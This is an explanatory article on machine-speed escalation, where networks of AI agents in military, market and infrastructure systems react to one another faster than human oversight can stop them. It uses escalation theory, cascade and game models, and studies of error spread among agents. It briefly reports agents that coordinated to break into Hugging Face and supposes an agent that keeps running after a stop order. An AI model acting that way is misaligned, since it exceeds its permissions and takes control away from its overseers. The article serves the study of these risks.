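# Machine-speed escalation: how networks of AI agents can outrun human intervention in military and infrastructure systems

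## What machine-speed escalation is

Machine-speed escalation occurs when automated systems act on one another's outputs and make a situation much more severe or widespread before people can understand it and stop it. Researchers discuss it in armed forces, whose automated defences might respond to each other faster than commanders could follow, and in markets, power grids and computer networks, where it can happen without anyone being hostile. The concern predates present-day AI, but it has become more pressing as companies and governments hand work to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to pursue a task over many steps and choose their own actions.

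In a hypothetical case, two neighbouring states that distrust each other leave AI agents to defend their military supply networks overnight. An agent on the first network runs a routine defensive scan, sending harmless queries to outside machines to find out which of them could reach the network. An agent on the second network classifies the queries as preparation for an attack, blocks the machines they came from and starts its own scan. The first agent detects the lost connections and the incoming scan, classifies the two together as an attack in progress, and disables the server behind the scan. That server also carried the second state's fuel-delivery schedule, and the second state's agents treat its loss as sabotage.

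The exchange period is the time that one round of action and automated reaction takes. The intervention time is the time people need to notice a problem, understand it, decide, and make a stop take effect. Suppose the exchange period is four seconds. The analyst on duty needs ten minutes to notice that the alerts are connected, ten more to work out that the other side's agents are reacting to her own, and another ten to get a decision from a superior and make the stop take effect. The intervention time is therefore half an hour, during which 450 rounds take place.

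The agents can do damage because of tool use, the ability to act on other systems, for example by running code, calling a service or tasking a sensor. They keep up the pace because of continuous execution, which means they don't pause for a person to approve the next step. They form a multi-agent system because their actions affect one another, even though nobody designed them to cooperate or expected them to interact. Density is the number of automated systems that can affect one another through shared airspace, networks, data or credentials. If a dozen allied networks had run similar agents over the same links, the density would have been higher and the exchange could have spread to them. Tight coupling means that a change in one component reaches another with little delay or slack. Fuel deliveries were tightly coupled to the server; a printed schedule at the depot would have loosened the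 coupling.

No agent in this story malfunctions. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that developers build and test their systems in isolation, and that errors which are tolerable in one system can compound in a network. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), such failures are hard to detect because they may lie solely in the interaction between two models, so an overseer who examines one model at a time could easily miss them.

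### Escalation and its three kinds

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds are subjective. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for a strike on an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their first use as a major escalation.

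In 1965, the American strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs leading from a crisis to all-out nuclear war. He meant it as a metaphor and a "scenario generator", according to the magazine Prospect, and chose a ladder partly because people can also climb down one.

In infrastructure, escalation means an increase in the severity or reach of harmful events, as when the loss of one overloaded line grows into a regional blackout. This definition differs from the military one because a power grid has no enemy whose opinion could set a threshold. A cascade is a sequence in which each failure or reaction triggers further ones.

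Privilege escalation is a separate term from computer security that means gaining more access rights than a system's owner granted. An intruder who turns a guest account into an administrator's account has escalated privileges, even if they do nothing further. Both kinds of escalation can happen in one incident, because an agent with wider rights can affect more systems, but gaining rights does not by itself make events more severe.

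RAND's study separates three ways in which conflicts escalate:

- **Deliberate escalation** occurs when a party knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to break a stalemate, and drew the United States into the war.
- **Inadvertent escalation** comes from an intended act whose actor did not expect others to see it as escalatory. In 1950 United Nations forces drove north through Korea, and China entered the war. Beijing had tried to signal that it would, too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had missed the message.
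- **Accidental escalation** comes from an act that the responsible authority did not intend. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities.

The scan in the invented case was inadvertent escalation. It would have been accidental if a software fault had sent the queries to machines the agent's owners had placed off limits. A general who read the morning report and ordered a strike would have escalated deliberately. One kind of escalation can set off another, as happened with the raids of 1940. Threats may deter deliberate escalation, but they cannot deter inadvertent escalation, because the people responsible do not know they face a choice and first need to learn where the other side's thresholds lie. *Dangerous Thresholds* recommends reliable equipment, training and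 clear rules of engagement to guard against accidents.

AI agents make it harder to distinguish inadvertent from accidental escalation. A commander who deploys an agent approves its general task but may never have considered the particular act it selects. The workable test is still what the responsible authority intended. The escalation was inadvertent if the commander wanted hostile servers disabled but misjudged how the neighbour would take it, and accidental if the commander never meant the agent to touch a foreign server. The same RAND study calls it almost axiomatic that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons." That is less obvious for a system that selects its own next action, although a person still decided to deploy it.

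According to an analysis from the MIT Center for International Studies, truly inadvertent wars are rare, and few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorization. The Korean and London cases fit this pattern, since both widened wars already under way. This history is some reassurance, but it comes from crises in which people carried out nearly every step, so it is weaker evidence about exchanges in which machines carry out many of them.

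### People in the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human in the loop, the first agent in the invented case would have proposed disabling the server and then waited. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The analyst at two in the morning was on the loop.

If either side has a person in the loop, the exchange can run only as fast as that person approves actions. When people are only on the loop, the exchange continues without their approval, and they have to catch up with it. Some arrangements appear to have a person in the loop but still run at the faster pace. If an operator approves a whole class of actions in advance, such as blocking any address that scores above some limit, each block happens without individual approval, and the operator is on the loop at best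 for those blocks.

Requiring human approval doesn't guarantee control either. Hammond and colleagues cite research on automation bias, people's tendency to defer to what an automated system recommends. An officer who has twenty seconds per request and a screen filled by the agent may approve everything. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in regular expert meetings since 2017, and the parties broadly agree that a human should keep a "meaningful" or "appropriate" level of control. This is usually taken to require timely and informed choices, and a stop button doesn't give the analyst the time or information to make them.

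### Fast compared with what

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave the clearest early statement of the problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued that even if people can in principle understand any machine they build, they may understand it too late, because understanding it may take longer than the machine takes to act. This can happen even when the machine is no more intelligent than its makers, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver can react and stop it.

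Wiener's other example involves a process much slower than a computer network. The owner of an automatic bottle factory sets it to maximum production. Unsold bottles pile up for months, and he goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped the factory six months earlier.

"Machine speed" is relative to how quickly people can intervene. Two states might have automated systems that set the number of border patrol drones each morning according to how many the neighbour flew the day before. Any official could keep up with one round a day, but if the ministry reviews the figures once a month, thirty rounds pass between reviews. Small steps add to the danger because, as RAND's study notes, escalation can proceed in increments that even those responsible do not recognise until afterwards. Its example is the American submarine campaign against Japanese shipping, which grew from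 near insignificance to the ruin of Japan's economy without any single action that changed the terms of the war. The danger depends on how many rounds fit into the intervention time and whether each round makes things worse, since an exchange in which every reaction is milder than the last will die out by itself.

Wiener also distinguished being able to stop a machine from knowing that it needs stopping. He compared an operator who has the ability but not the knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because no signal tells him where his limbs are.

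Defence writers often mean something narrower by the phrase. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes a cycle as running at machine speed when the machine observes, orients, decides and acts without human approval. The author wants people to keep most defence decisions, but worries about a specific class of decisions in which an adversary that removes the human would act faster. This argument is about who wins a single exchange and does not address what happens when both sides follow the same reasoning.

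### From warning systems to AI agents

Wiener expected that learning machines would one day program the launch of nuclear weapons, and that they would have to learn from war games because no one could supply enough experience of real nuclear war. If the rules of the game did not match what a country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

The Soviet Union later partly automated nuclear launch with its Perimeter system, which was designed to guarantee a launch if the leadership were incapacitated. Hammond and colleagues describe the system as automatic and largely irrevocable. Soviet missile warning still involved human judgement. In 1983 the officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a satellite alarm as a malfunction, which had been triggered by sunlight reflected from cloud tops. In his book *Army of None*, quoted in a review by AI and Faith, the former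 US Army Ranger Paul Scharre remarks that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

Automated trading then provided an example of machines reacting to machines. In the flash crash of 2010, the main US share index lost over 1,000 points and regained most of them within about fifteen minutes. People who study autonomous weapons began to use the example. Briefing slides by Scharre (2018) list stock trading with the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems as experience with autonomous systems in adversarial settings, and include unintended escalation among the risks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he asked whether there could be a "flash war", a conflict that interacting automated systems start or widen before leaders can intervene.

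Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) wrote in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that accidents in automated warfare could spiral out of control before humans can intervene. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the comparison with trading algorithms and adds that a market crash costs only money. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario similar to the invented case above, but with drone fleets instead of network agents. Each state hard-codes "red lines" for the defence of its territory, one violation triggers an automated response that crosses a deeper line, and the sequence ends in a war that kills almost everyone. The scenario shows at most that these steps can follow from one another. Several writers have used the stock-market comparison, but repeating it has not made it stronger evidence about war.

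AI agents have since made the interacting systems less hypothetical. Early in 2025, Hammond and colleagues still called groups of advanced agents relatively rare, though some agents were already trading large assets or recommending actions to commanders. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work in isolation, and that in 2026 some of them coordinated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

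### What would count as evidence

Machine-speed escalation can involve fast failure, loss of human control, and escalation between adversaries. These three are easily confused, but an instance of one is not evidence for the others. A faulty update that disables a million computers in a minute is a fast failure, but the damage comes from one source and the computers do not react to each other. An agent that keeps running after its operators order it to stop is out of human control, even if it works slowly and alone. Two governments that exchange strikes for a month, each on a leader's explicit order, are escalating as adversaries with people in charge throughout.

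The evidence comes from formal models, strategic argument, controlled experiments with simulated crises, failures of automated markets and infrastructure, incidents with AI agents, and military accidents and operations. In each case, the question is whether events escalated through interaction and whether people could have stopped them in time.

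## How delay, feedback and connection produce runaway growth

Simple mathematical models can show what machine-speed escalation would require, but they cannot prove that it will happen. Delay, feedback and connection contribute in different ways, so this section examines each separately before combining them. The worked examples use illustrative numbers, not measurements, to keep the arithmetic easy.

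### Growth during the intervention time

Suppose a team of network operators needs 20 seconds to notice a problem, 40 to understand it and 20 to decide what to do, and the stop command then takes 10 seconds to reach every machine. Their intervention time, T, is the total, 90 seconds. If the exchange period, d, is 2 seconds, T/d = 45 rounds pass before the stop works.

Suppose also that each round multiplies the size of the response, such as the number of servers the agents block or drones they launch, by a constant factor, g. By the time the stop takes effect, the response is g^(T/d) times its original size. If g is 1.1, each reaction is only 10% larger than the one before, and an observer comparing two consecutive rounds would see little to worry about. But after 45 rounds the response has grown about 73-fold. Most of the growth comes late. The response is about 17 times its original size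 when the team finishes working out what is happening, and it grows another fourfold while they decide on and carry out the stop.

With g = 0.9, the response shrinks to less than 1% of its original size in the same 45 rounds, and the exchange is practically over before anyone intervenes. If a round takes an hour, a team with a T of four hours faces a far smaller problem than the first team, even though it takes 160 times as long to react. Only four rounds pass in that time, so even with g = 1.1 the response grows by just 46%.

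Because T/d is an exponent, modest changes in it have large effects. Halving the intervention time to 45 seconds, or doubling the exchange period, cuts the growth from 73-fold to about 8.5-fold. The exchange grows only if g is above 1, regardless of speed.

### Two sides that answer each other

In a conflict, g depends on both sides. Suppose the first side answers every hostile act with one that is a times as large, and the second side answers with one that is b times as large. If the second side commits an act of size 1, the first side answers with an act of size a, and the second side then answers with an act of size ab. If a round means that each side has answered once, g equals ab, and the exchange grows only if ab exceeds 1.

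One side can therefore damp the exchange if it is restrained enough. If a is 1.5 and b is 0.6, ab is 0.9 and the exchange dies out, even though the first side always hits back harder than it was hit. With b at 0.8, the second side still answers every act with a smaller one, and its commanders could believe they are calming things down, but ab is 1.2 and the exchange grows. Misperception can also make the exchange grow. If the second side aims for a b of 0.6 but its software overestimates every incoming act by a quarter, its actual b is 0.75 and ab rises to about 1.13.

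The English meteorologist and pacifist Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of mathematical weather forecasting, worked out a similar condition for arms races in the first half of the twentieth century. He let x and y stand for the armaments of two rivals and described how each changes over time:

dx/dt = ky − mx + r

dy/dt = lx − ny + s

Here k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, and m and n measure how much cost and fatigue slow each side's buildup. r and s stand for grievances, which would lead a state to arm even if its rival had no weapons. The race settles at a stable level if mn is greater than kl, and runs away if kl is greater.

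If y stays fixed, the first side arms until its reaction balances its fatigue, and each extra unit of y eventually adds k/m units of x. The ratio k/m therefore corresponds to a, and l/n likewise corresponds to b, so "kl is greater than mn" is equivalent to "ab is greater than 1".

Grievances affect where the race settles in these equations, but not whether it is stable. A mathematically stable race can still settle at a dangerous level of arms. With m, n, r and s all equal to 1, each state settles at 2 units of arms if both reaction strengths are 0.5, and at 10 units if both are 0.9.

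Speed has no effect on stability either, as long as everything speeds up together. If reactions and fatigue both worked a thousand times faster, kl and mn would both be a million times larger, and which of them is greater would not change. Automation is destabilising in Richardson's model if it speeds up reactions but leaves fatigue at human pace. This is plausible, because budgets, tiredness and second thoughts all restrain people slowly, and some of them don't apply to software. Hammond and colleagues mention models from catastrophe theory in which a mostly slow system with a few fast elements can shift abruptly, but caution that it is not always clear how well such models fit real events.

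The same survey cites Richardson for the claim that feedback loops can lead to military conflict. His equations better support a narrower claim about when mutual reaction would be unstable. Scholars still disagree about whether arms races make war more likely, and the equations do not account for what leaders want.

### Density and the cascade threshold

So far each act has reached one opponent, but in a network an event may reach many systems at once. Suppose each event can reach c systems, and each of those reacts with probability p, creating a new event. Each event then causes cp further events on average, and a cascade can run away when cp exceeds 1.

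If p is 0.04, each system ignores 96% of the events that reach it. When c is 20, cp is 0.8, and the expected total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ..., or five events including the one that started the cascade. When c is 30, cp is 1.2, and the average number of new events grows by 20% at each step. A single starting event then leads to an average of about 38 new events in the twentieth step alone. The two networks differ only in how many systems each system can reach, so testing the systems one at a time would give identical results for both.

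Even above the threshold, many cascades die out. With c = 30, about two-thirds do, usually early, because by chance the first few events set off nothing further. If engineers tested such a network by triggering three single events, there would be roughly a 30% chance that all three cascades died out and the network wrongly appeared safe. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) applies the same kind of threshold to AI agents that build on one another's claims. Cascades stay small when each claim leads to fewer than one new claim on average and grow rapidly when it leads to more than one. Close to one, their sizes vary so much that a handful of trials would reveal little.

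Hammond and colleagues expect AI to make networks larger, faster and denser. Owners can copy software agents cheaply, which adds systems. Agents pass on information and act quickly, which shortens the exchange period. General-purpose agents can deal with many more kinds of partner, which raises c. A runaway cascade is still not inevitable, because p could fall at the same time. For example, an operator who raises c from 20 to 30 but cuts p from 0.04 to 0.025 lowers cp from 0.8 to 0.75.

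### False triggers under continuous execution

Agents that run without pauses have many opportunities to start a cascade. If 1,000 agents each make 60 decisions an hour and wrongly detect a threat once in 100,000 decisions, the expected number of false triggers is 1,000 × 60 ÷ 100,000 = 0.6 an hour, or about 14 a day. The error rate would look excellent in testing, because a trial of 10,000 decisions would find no false triggers about nine times out of ten.

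The effect of these triggers depends on the network. With cp = 0.8, the operators would see about 14 small cascades a day, averaging five events each. With cp = 1.2, about a third of the triggers would start runaway cascades, or four or five a day. Making the agents ten times as accurate would reduce this to about one every two days, but the operators would gain more by bringing cp below 1.

The average also doesn't show whether errors occur separately or together. Agents that run on the same model may all misread the same input in the same way. In the extreme case, all 1,000 go wrong together, and the same average of 0.6 an hour means a burst of 1,000 false triggers about once every ten weeks. Operators who had planned for one or two at a time would be unprepared. Hammond and colleagues consider correlated failures likely because most agents may end up running on a few expensive models trained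 on overlapping data.

Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System writing in a personal capacity, develop this point mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). They find that when agents share a model, adding more agents does not reduce the risk from a fault in that model, much as a bank gains little safety from lending to a thousand firms that all depend on the same customer. Agents that defer to one another can also fail together without a shared fault if their deference increases under stress. Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative and say the central open problem is calibrating them against real deployments.

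### Human review as a queue

Requiring a person's approval would catch some false triggers, provided there are enough reviewers. If agents send 300 requests an hour and a careful review takes two minutes, the reviews require 600 minutes of work every hour, which fully occupies ten people.

If 300 requests arrive each hour and eight reviewers can handle 240, the backlog grows by 60 an hour. After one hour, a new request waits 15 minutes. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 480 requests are waiting and a new one waits two hours. The reviewers could keep up by cutting the time they spend on each request from two minutes to 96 seconds, but they would then give each one too little attention, which is harder to spot in the statistics than a backlog. Even ten reviewers would fall behind at times, because requests arrive unevenly and reviewers can't use idle time to work on requests that haven't arrived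 yet.

The queue also means that the growth model can't safely treat T as fixed. If a growing exchange produces more requests, the wait lengthens and T rises. The most important request may be behind several hundred routine ones. When a person is in the loop, actions don't happen until they are approved, but a defence that needs two hours for each decision is of little use, and its owners will be tempted to approve whole classes of action in advance. With people on the loop, the actions happen anyway, and the backlog is made up of actions nobody has reviewed yet. Experiments are needed to show how well real supervisors cope with such loads.

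Review is also useless if it comes after an act that nobody can undo. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when an event is irreversible, no policy for monitoring agents while they run changes the eventual probability of catastrophe, and only structural prevention beforehand reduces it. The proof assumes that whoever is monitoring cannot control the irreversible step, so the result is not very surprising. It does not apply when a person must approve each missile launch, because that person can stop the launch. It applies better to an agent with standing permission to delete data or fire weapons, and is a reason to be careful about giving such permission.

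### Normal accidents and the reply from high-reliability research

The cascade model takes c as known, but the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that for some technologies nobody can know it. He classified systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled one, failures spread before anyone can interrupt them. Perrow argued that where a system has both properties, small failures will eventually combine and spread in a way no one foresaw. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

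Perrow's leading example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. It began with a minor problem in the flow of cooling water. A relief valve then stuck open, while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. Perrow thought that blaming the operators, as investigators often do after such events, misplaced the cause. He also warned that safety devices can create new paths to an accident because they add parts and connections.

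Perrow's two properties correspond fairly closely to the quantities in the models. Hidden interactions make the true c larger than the engineers' diagram shows, and they lengthen the part of T that people spend on understanding. Tight coupling raises p and shortens d. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) look for hidden interactions among AI agents in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. In their scenario of a smart electricity grid, trading agents can herd and make prices volatile, or develop ways of communicating that nobody designed. The scenarios help identify mechanisms but don't include probabilities, and the study describes research on such risks as only beginning.

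Perrow also saw an organisational dilemma. When a system's parts interact in complex ways, people on the spot need the freedom to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time for this, so responses have to be drilled and centralised. He thought an organisation could not do both well.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying organisations that combined complexity and tight coupling, yet had far fewer serious accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest. They called air traffic control, naval aircraft carriers and some nuclear power plants high-reliability organisations. These organisations train constantly, treat near misses as warnings, pay for spare capacity and let whoever knows most about a problem take charge of it. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can call off a landing. This rule shortens T because the person who notices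 a danger does not have to wait for a superior to decide.

Neither side has a decisive test. A long run without accidents may show good management or good luck, and the Berkeley group chose its cases because they were successful. Perrow's theory is hard to refute, since its defenders can always say that the accident has not happened yet or that the system was less tightly coupled than it appeared. But the high-reliability argument seems weaker for machine-speed escalation than for aircraft carriers. The crews the Berkeley group studied belonged to one organisation, trained together and worked at a pace people could follow. Two rival armed forces do not share a safety culture, and in an exchange that takes 2 seconds per round, a sailor with the right to stop everything may not have time to use it. High-reliability practices can still reduce false triggers within each force and make its responses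 more restrained.

### Cascades among AI agents

Recent work has begun to test whether AI agents behave as cascade models predict. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow a single false claim through a group of agents that read one another's messages. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability δ, and each neighbour that has adopted it passes it on with probability β. Early growth requires

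βρ(A) > δ

where A is the table of who reads whom and ρ(A), its spectral radius, works as an effective number of neighbours. If every agent reads messages from exactly c others, ρ(A) equals c. If agents also drop a claim after one round, δ is 1, and the condition becomes cp > 1 with β in place of p.

The extra term accounts for reactions that persist from one round to the next. The network with c = 20 and p = 0.04 was safe when each reaction lasted one round. If reactions last two rounds on average, δ is 0.5, and the same cp of 0.8 is more than enough for growth.

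In a controlled test, Xie and colleagues put an outdated but plausible notice about a change of data source in one agent's instructions and counted how many other agents came to rely on it. They used six common software frameworks for building groups of agents. In five of them, every agent adopted the error, even in set-ups with a designated reviewer. The best-fitting values of β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 depending on the network's shape, and δ was never above 0.025, so the agents hardly ever corrected themselves. An ordinary mistake in a message might spread less easily, because this notice sat in an agent's standing instructions, which agents have good reason to trust.

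How far an error spread depended heavily on where it began. In the framework LangGraph, where a supervising agent directs several workers, an error that began with the supervisor infected the whole group, while one that began with a worker infected 9.7% of it. A single average value of c would hide this difference. Correcting an error later also meant dealing with more contaminated work, on average 1.0 round for a correction at the second step and 3.9 rounds for one at the sixth. This increase was steady, unlike the explosive growth in the 73-fold example.

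The growth condition also has a gap in strictly one-way chains, where no agent receives output from a later one. In such a chain, ρ(A) is zero and the formula predicts no growth, although an error can still travel from one end to the other. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, avoid this problem by adding up the effects along every path of a workflow that has a definite end. They run each task twice, once normally and once with an error inserted, and measure how much each agent's input and output change. An agent may amplify, weaken or correct the error. They then combine the measurements from each agent to predict how strongly the final answer will respond.

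Across three models from the Qwen family and six kinds of workflow, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed results (1 is a perfect ordering), compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. This is encouraging because it means the equivalents of g and p can be measured. The method also shows where a correction helps most. Giving retrieved evidence to the agent it identified raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points. However, the predictions could rank results well and still get their sizes wrong, and the workflows were fixed and cooperative.

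Escalation also needs feedback, in which later agents react to what earlier ones did and add to the signal. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, using 13 models and a harmless task. Agents picked four songs from a list of 48 unfamiliar titles, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. In some groups they could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song, but in a comparison group they could not. For each model and each of two levels of influence, the researchers ran eight parallel groups of 720 agents to see whether the same songs won each time.

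When song titles appeared in order of popularity, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the comparison group did, for all 13 models. In the original experiment with people, which this design followed, later choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups. The AI agents' later choices moved both towards and away from it, and the average change was close to zero when influence was strong. In terms of Xie's model, δ worked in the human groups but was not dependable in the AI groups.

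The comparison with people is loose because the human participants listened to the songs, while the agents only read the lyrics. Hashemi and colleagues say a matched human study is needed. More capable models were less prone to herding, and GPT-5 came close to the human level on one measure. The researchers expect models to herd even less on simple tasks as they improve, but they found that less herding did not ensure self-correction. The agents had no opponents and nothing at stake, so the experiment shows that AI agents can sustain a feedback loop, but not whether they would do so by attacking each other.

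### What the models leave out

The growth model has no upper limit. In the invented case of the two supply networks, 450 rounds passed before the analyst's stop took effect. With g = 1.1, the response grows by a factor of about four billion billion in the model over that time, but the agents would have run out of servers to disable long before then. Xie and colleagues include this saturation by letting only agents that have not yet adopted an error catch it, so growth slows as fewer such agents remain. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* lists limited agents, context, communication capacity and task depth as caps on a cascade. Saturation makes the arithmetic realistic, but it doesn't provide safety, because a cascade that stops only when every server is down has already done all the damage it could.

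Another omission is damping, which can change during an exchange. Fuel and ammunition run low, network limits slow the traffic, and alarmed officials order restraint. These would lower g as the exchange grows, and might bring it below 1 well before T is over. Damping can also weaken as events get worse, as with the overloaded reviewers and the agents that defer more under stress. A constant g cannot represent either change.

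The models also assume that each agent keeps following the same rule. Real agents may recognise that they are caught in an exchange and stop, or they may switch to a harsher response because mild ones have failed. Learning makes their behaviour harder to predict, as Hammond and colleagues describe. Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards, settles on the best strategy under modest conditions when one agent uses it, but several agents using it together can cycle without ever settling. In some mathematical models, chaos becomes normal as the number of learning agents increases, so tiny differences at the start lead to completely different outcomes. When their survey appeared in early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no such chaos in the most advanced AI systems, and most of the evidence came from small abstract games.

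Even if the models had the right form, their results would depend on numbers that nobody knows well. Over 45 rounds, g = 1.05 gives ninefold growth, g = 1.1 gives 73-fold and g = 1.15 gives 539-fold. An analyst who could estimate g to within 5% still couldn't tell whether to expect a nuisance or a disaster. It isn't even clear what to measure in escalation between states, because thresholds are subjective and one blocked server may matter more to the other side than fifty others. Yu and colleagues could measure how their agents respond because they ran all of them. A government can estimate a by doing the same with its own systems, but it has to guess b because it has no such access to its rival's.

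## Whether fast machines would start or widen a war

Without measurements of a rival's forces, writers on strategy have tried to work out what rivals would choose to build and what would follow. The best-known result is the flash-war argument. Paul Scharre restated it in an interview that Luisa Rodriguez recorded for 80,000 Hours in October 2025. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, had already set out a fuller version. The argument has five premises:

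1. Acting faster than an opponent gives a military advantage.
2. Rivals therefore hand decisions to machines, each partly because the other might.
3. The two sides' machines interact in ways that neither side can predict.
4. The interaction crosses a political threshold, so that leaders see it as war or as a new level of war.
5. Leaders cannot reverse it in time.

A flash war happens only if all five conditions hold in the same crisis. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the chance of a flash war would be about 17% in one crisis. Over five such crises, the chance of at least one flash war would be about 60%. The 70% figure is invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real probabilities.

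### From a fast engagement to a war

Speed clearly helps in short engagements. A remotely piloted aircraft loses time sending data to its operator and waiting for a command. Altmann and Sauer expect people to keep a role only where forces have a few seconds to communicate and a few minutes to think. Navies have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles since at least the 1980s, because crews could not react in time. But an advantage of a few seconds in an engagement does not necessarily win a war. Scharre thinks armies gain more from finding good ways to use a technology than from having it first. He also observes that drones seem to have made the front in Ukraine more static, because neither side can gather troops for an assault unseen.

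To show how machines might surprise their owners, Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms, large groups of cooperating drones, stationed close together during a severe crisis. Each swarm's software has a split second to respond to signs of an attack, either by evading or by firing before the enemy destroys the swarm. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other swarm or a simple malfunction could start the shooting. The two sides cannot test the encounter in advance, because neither would share its software with the other.

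Altmann and Sauer's civilian example dates from 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. This is good evidence that mutual reactions can escalate without anyone intending it, but poor evidence about speed, because the price rose over weeks and either seller could have checked it. Unpredictable interactions also need not escalate. In the growth models, an exchange dies out if one side responds mildly enough. Altmann and Sauer accept that swarms would not always escalate, and that their mechanism requires both sides to have autonomous weapons.

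Writers give less attention to how fighting between machines would lead to war between states. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If leaders generally think this way, two swarms could destroy a thousand drones and their governments might still treat the clash as an incident rather than a war.

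The threshold is easier to cross if the machines hit something more valuable. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes several ways this could happen. An autonomous weapon might strike a regional command centre connected to the enemy's nuclear forces. Software defending a network might stray into the other side's strategic systems. A third state might hack one side's weapons and use them to widen the war, hoping its two rivals would exhaust each other.

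The last premise rests on a contrast with stock exchanges, which can suspend trading when prices move too fast. Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack such fail-safes. Altmann and Sauer explain that no authority above states can impose a halt on both sides. Each government can still switch off its own systems, but doing so alone exposes its forces to an enemy that keeps firing.

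Two swarms could also destroy each other within a minute, leaving nothing to switch off. Both governments would then decide what to do next at human speed, but they would be angry and short of facts. A war seems more likely to start this way, with machines causing the first escalation and leaders choosing the next, than to be fought entirely by machines.

### When delegation pays

A simple game illustrates the pressure to delegate. Two states each choose whether to keep human approval for attacks or delegate the decision to machines. If both keep approval, each scores 0. A state that delegates alone gains 4 from being faster, while its rival loses 8 because defeat may threaten its survival. Delegating always lowers a state's score by 1 because of accidents and bad decisions. If both delegate, neither is faster, and the interaction between their systems lowers each score by another 2. In each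 cell below, the first state's score comes first.

| | Second state keeps approval | Second state delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **First state keeps approval** | 0, 0 | −8, 3 |
| **First state delegates** | 3, −8 | −3, −3 |

The first state does better by delegating, whatever the second does. It scores 3 instead of 0 if its rival keeps human approval, and −3 instead of −8 if its rival delegates. The second state reasons the same way, so both delegate and score −3, although both would score 0 if they kept human approval. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

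The result depends heavily on how bad the machines' mistakes are. If accidents and bad decisions take 5 points off a state's score instead of 1, a state that delegates alone scores −1, and mutual delegation gives each −7. Neither state now wants to delegate first, but each would still follow a rival that did, because −7 is better than the −8 it would get by keeping human approval. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Mutual restraint and mutual delegation are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state believes about the other. With these numbers, a state should keep human approval if it thinks the chance that its rival has delegated is below 50%. If the penalty rises to 7, delegating is worse than keeping human approval whatever the rival does.

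Mutual restraint is therefore stable when delegating to machines would harm a state more than being faster alone would help it. A rival's delegation forces a state to follow only if being slower would hurt it more than the accidents and the interaction between the two sides' machines combined. A state can reduce the harm of being slower by making itself harder to defeat quickly, for example by dispersing its forces and keeping backups of its networks.

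Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, described something close to an assurance game in 2016. According to Altmann and Sauer, he said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines and would delegate only where events move faster than humans can react, such as in cyber and electronic warfare. But he conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider. Scharre quotes Work later asking how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. The answer depends on how bad the decisions are. A force that keeps firing at decoys and its own aircraft gains less from its speed, and its enemy has less reason to copy it.

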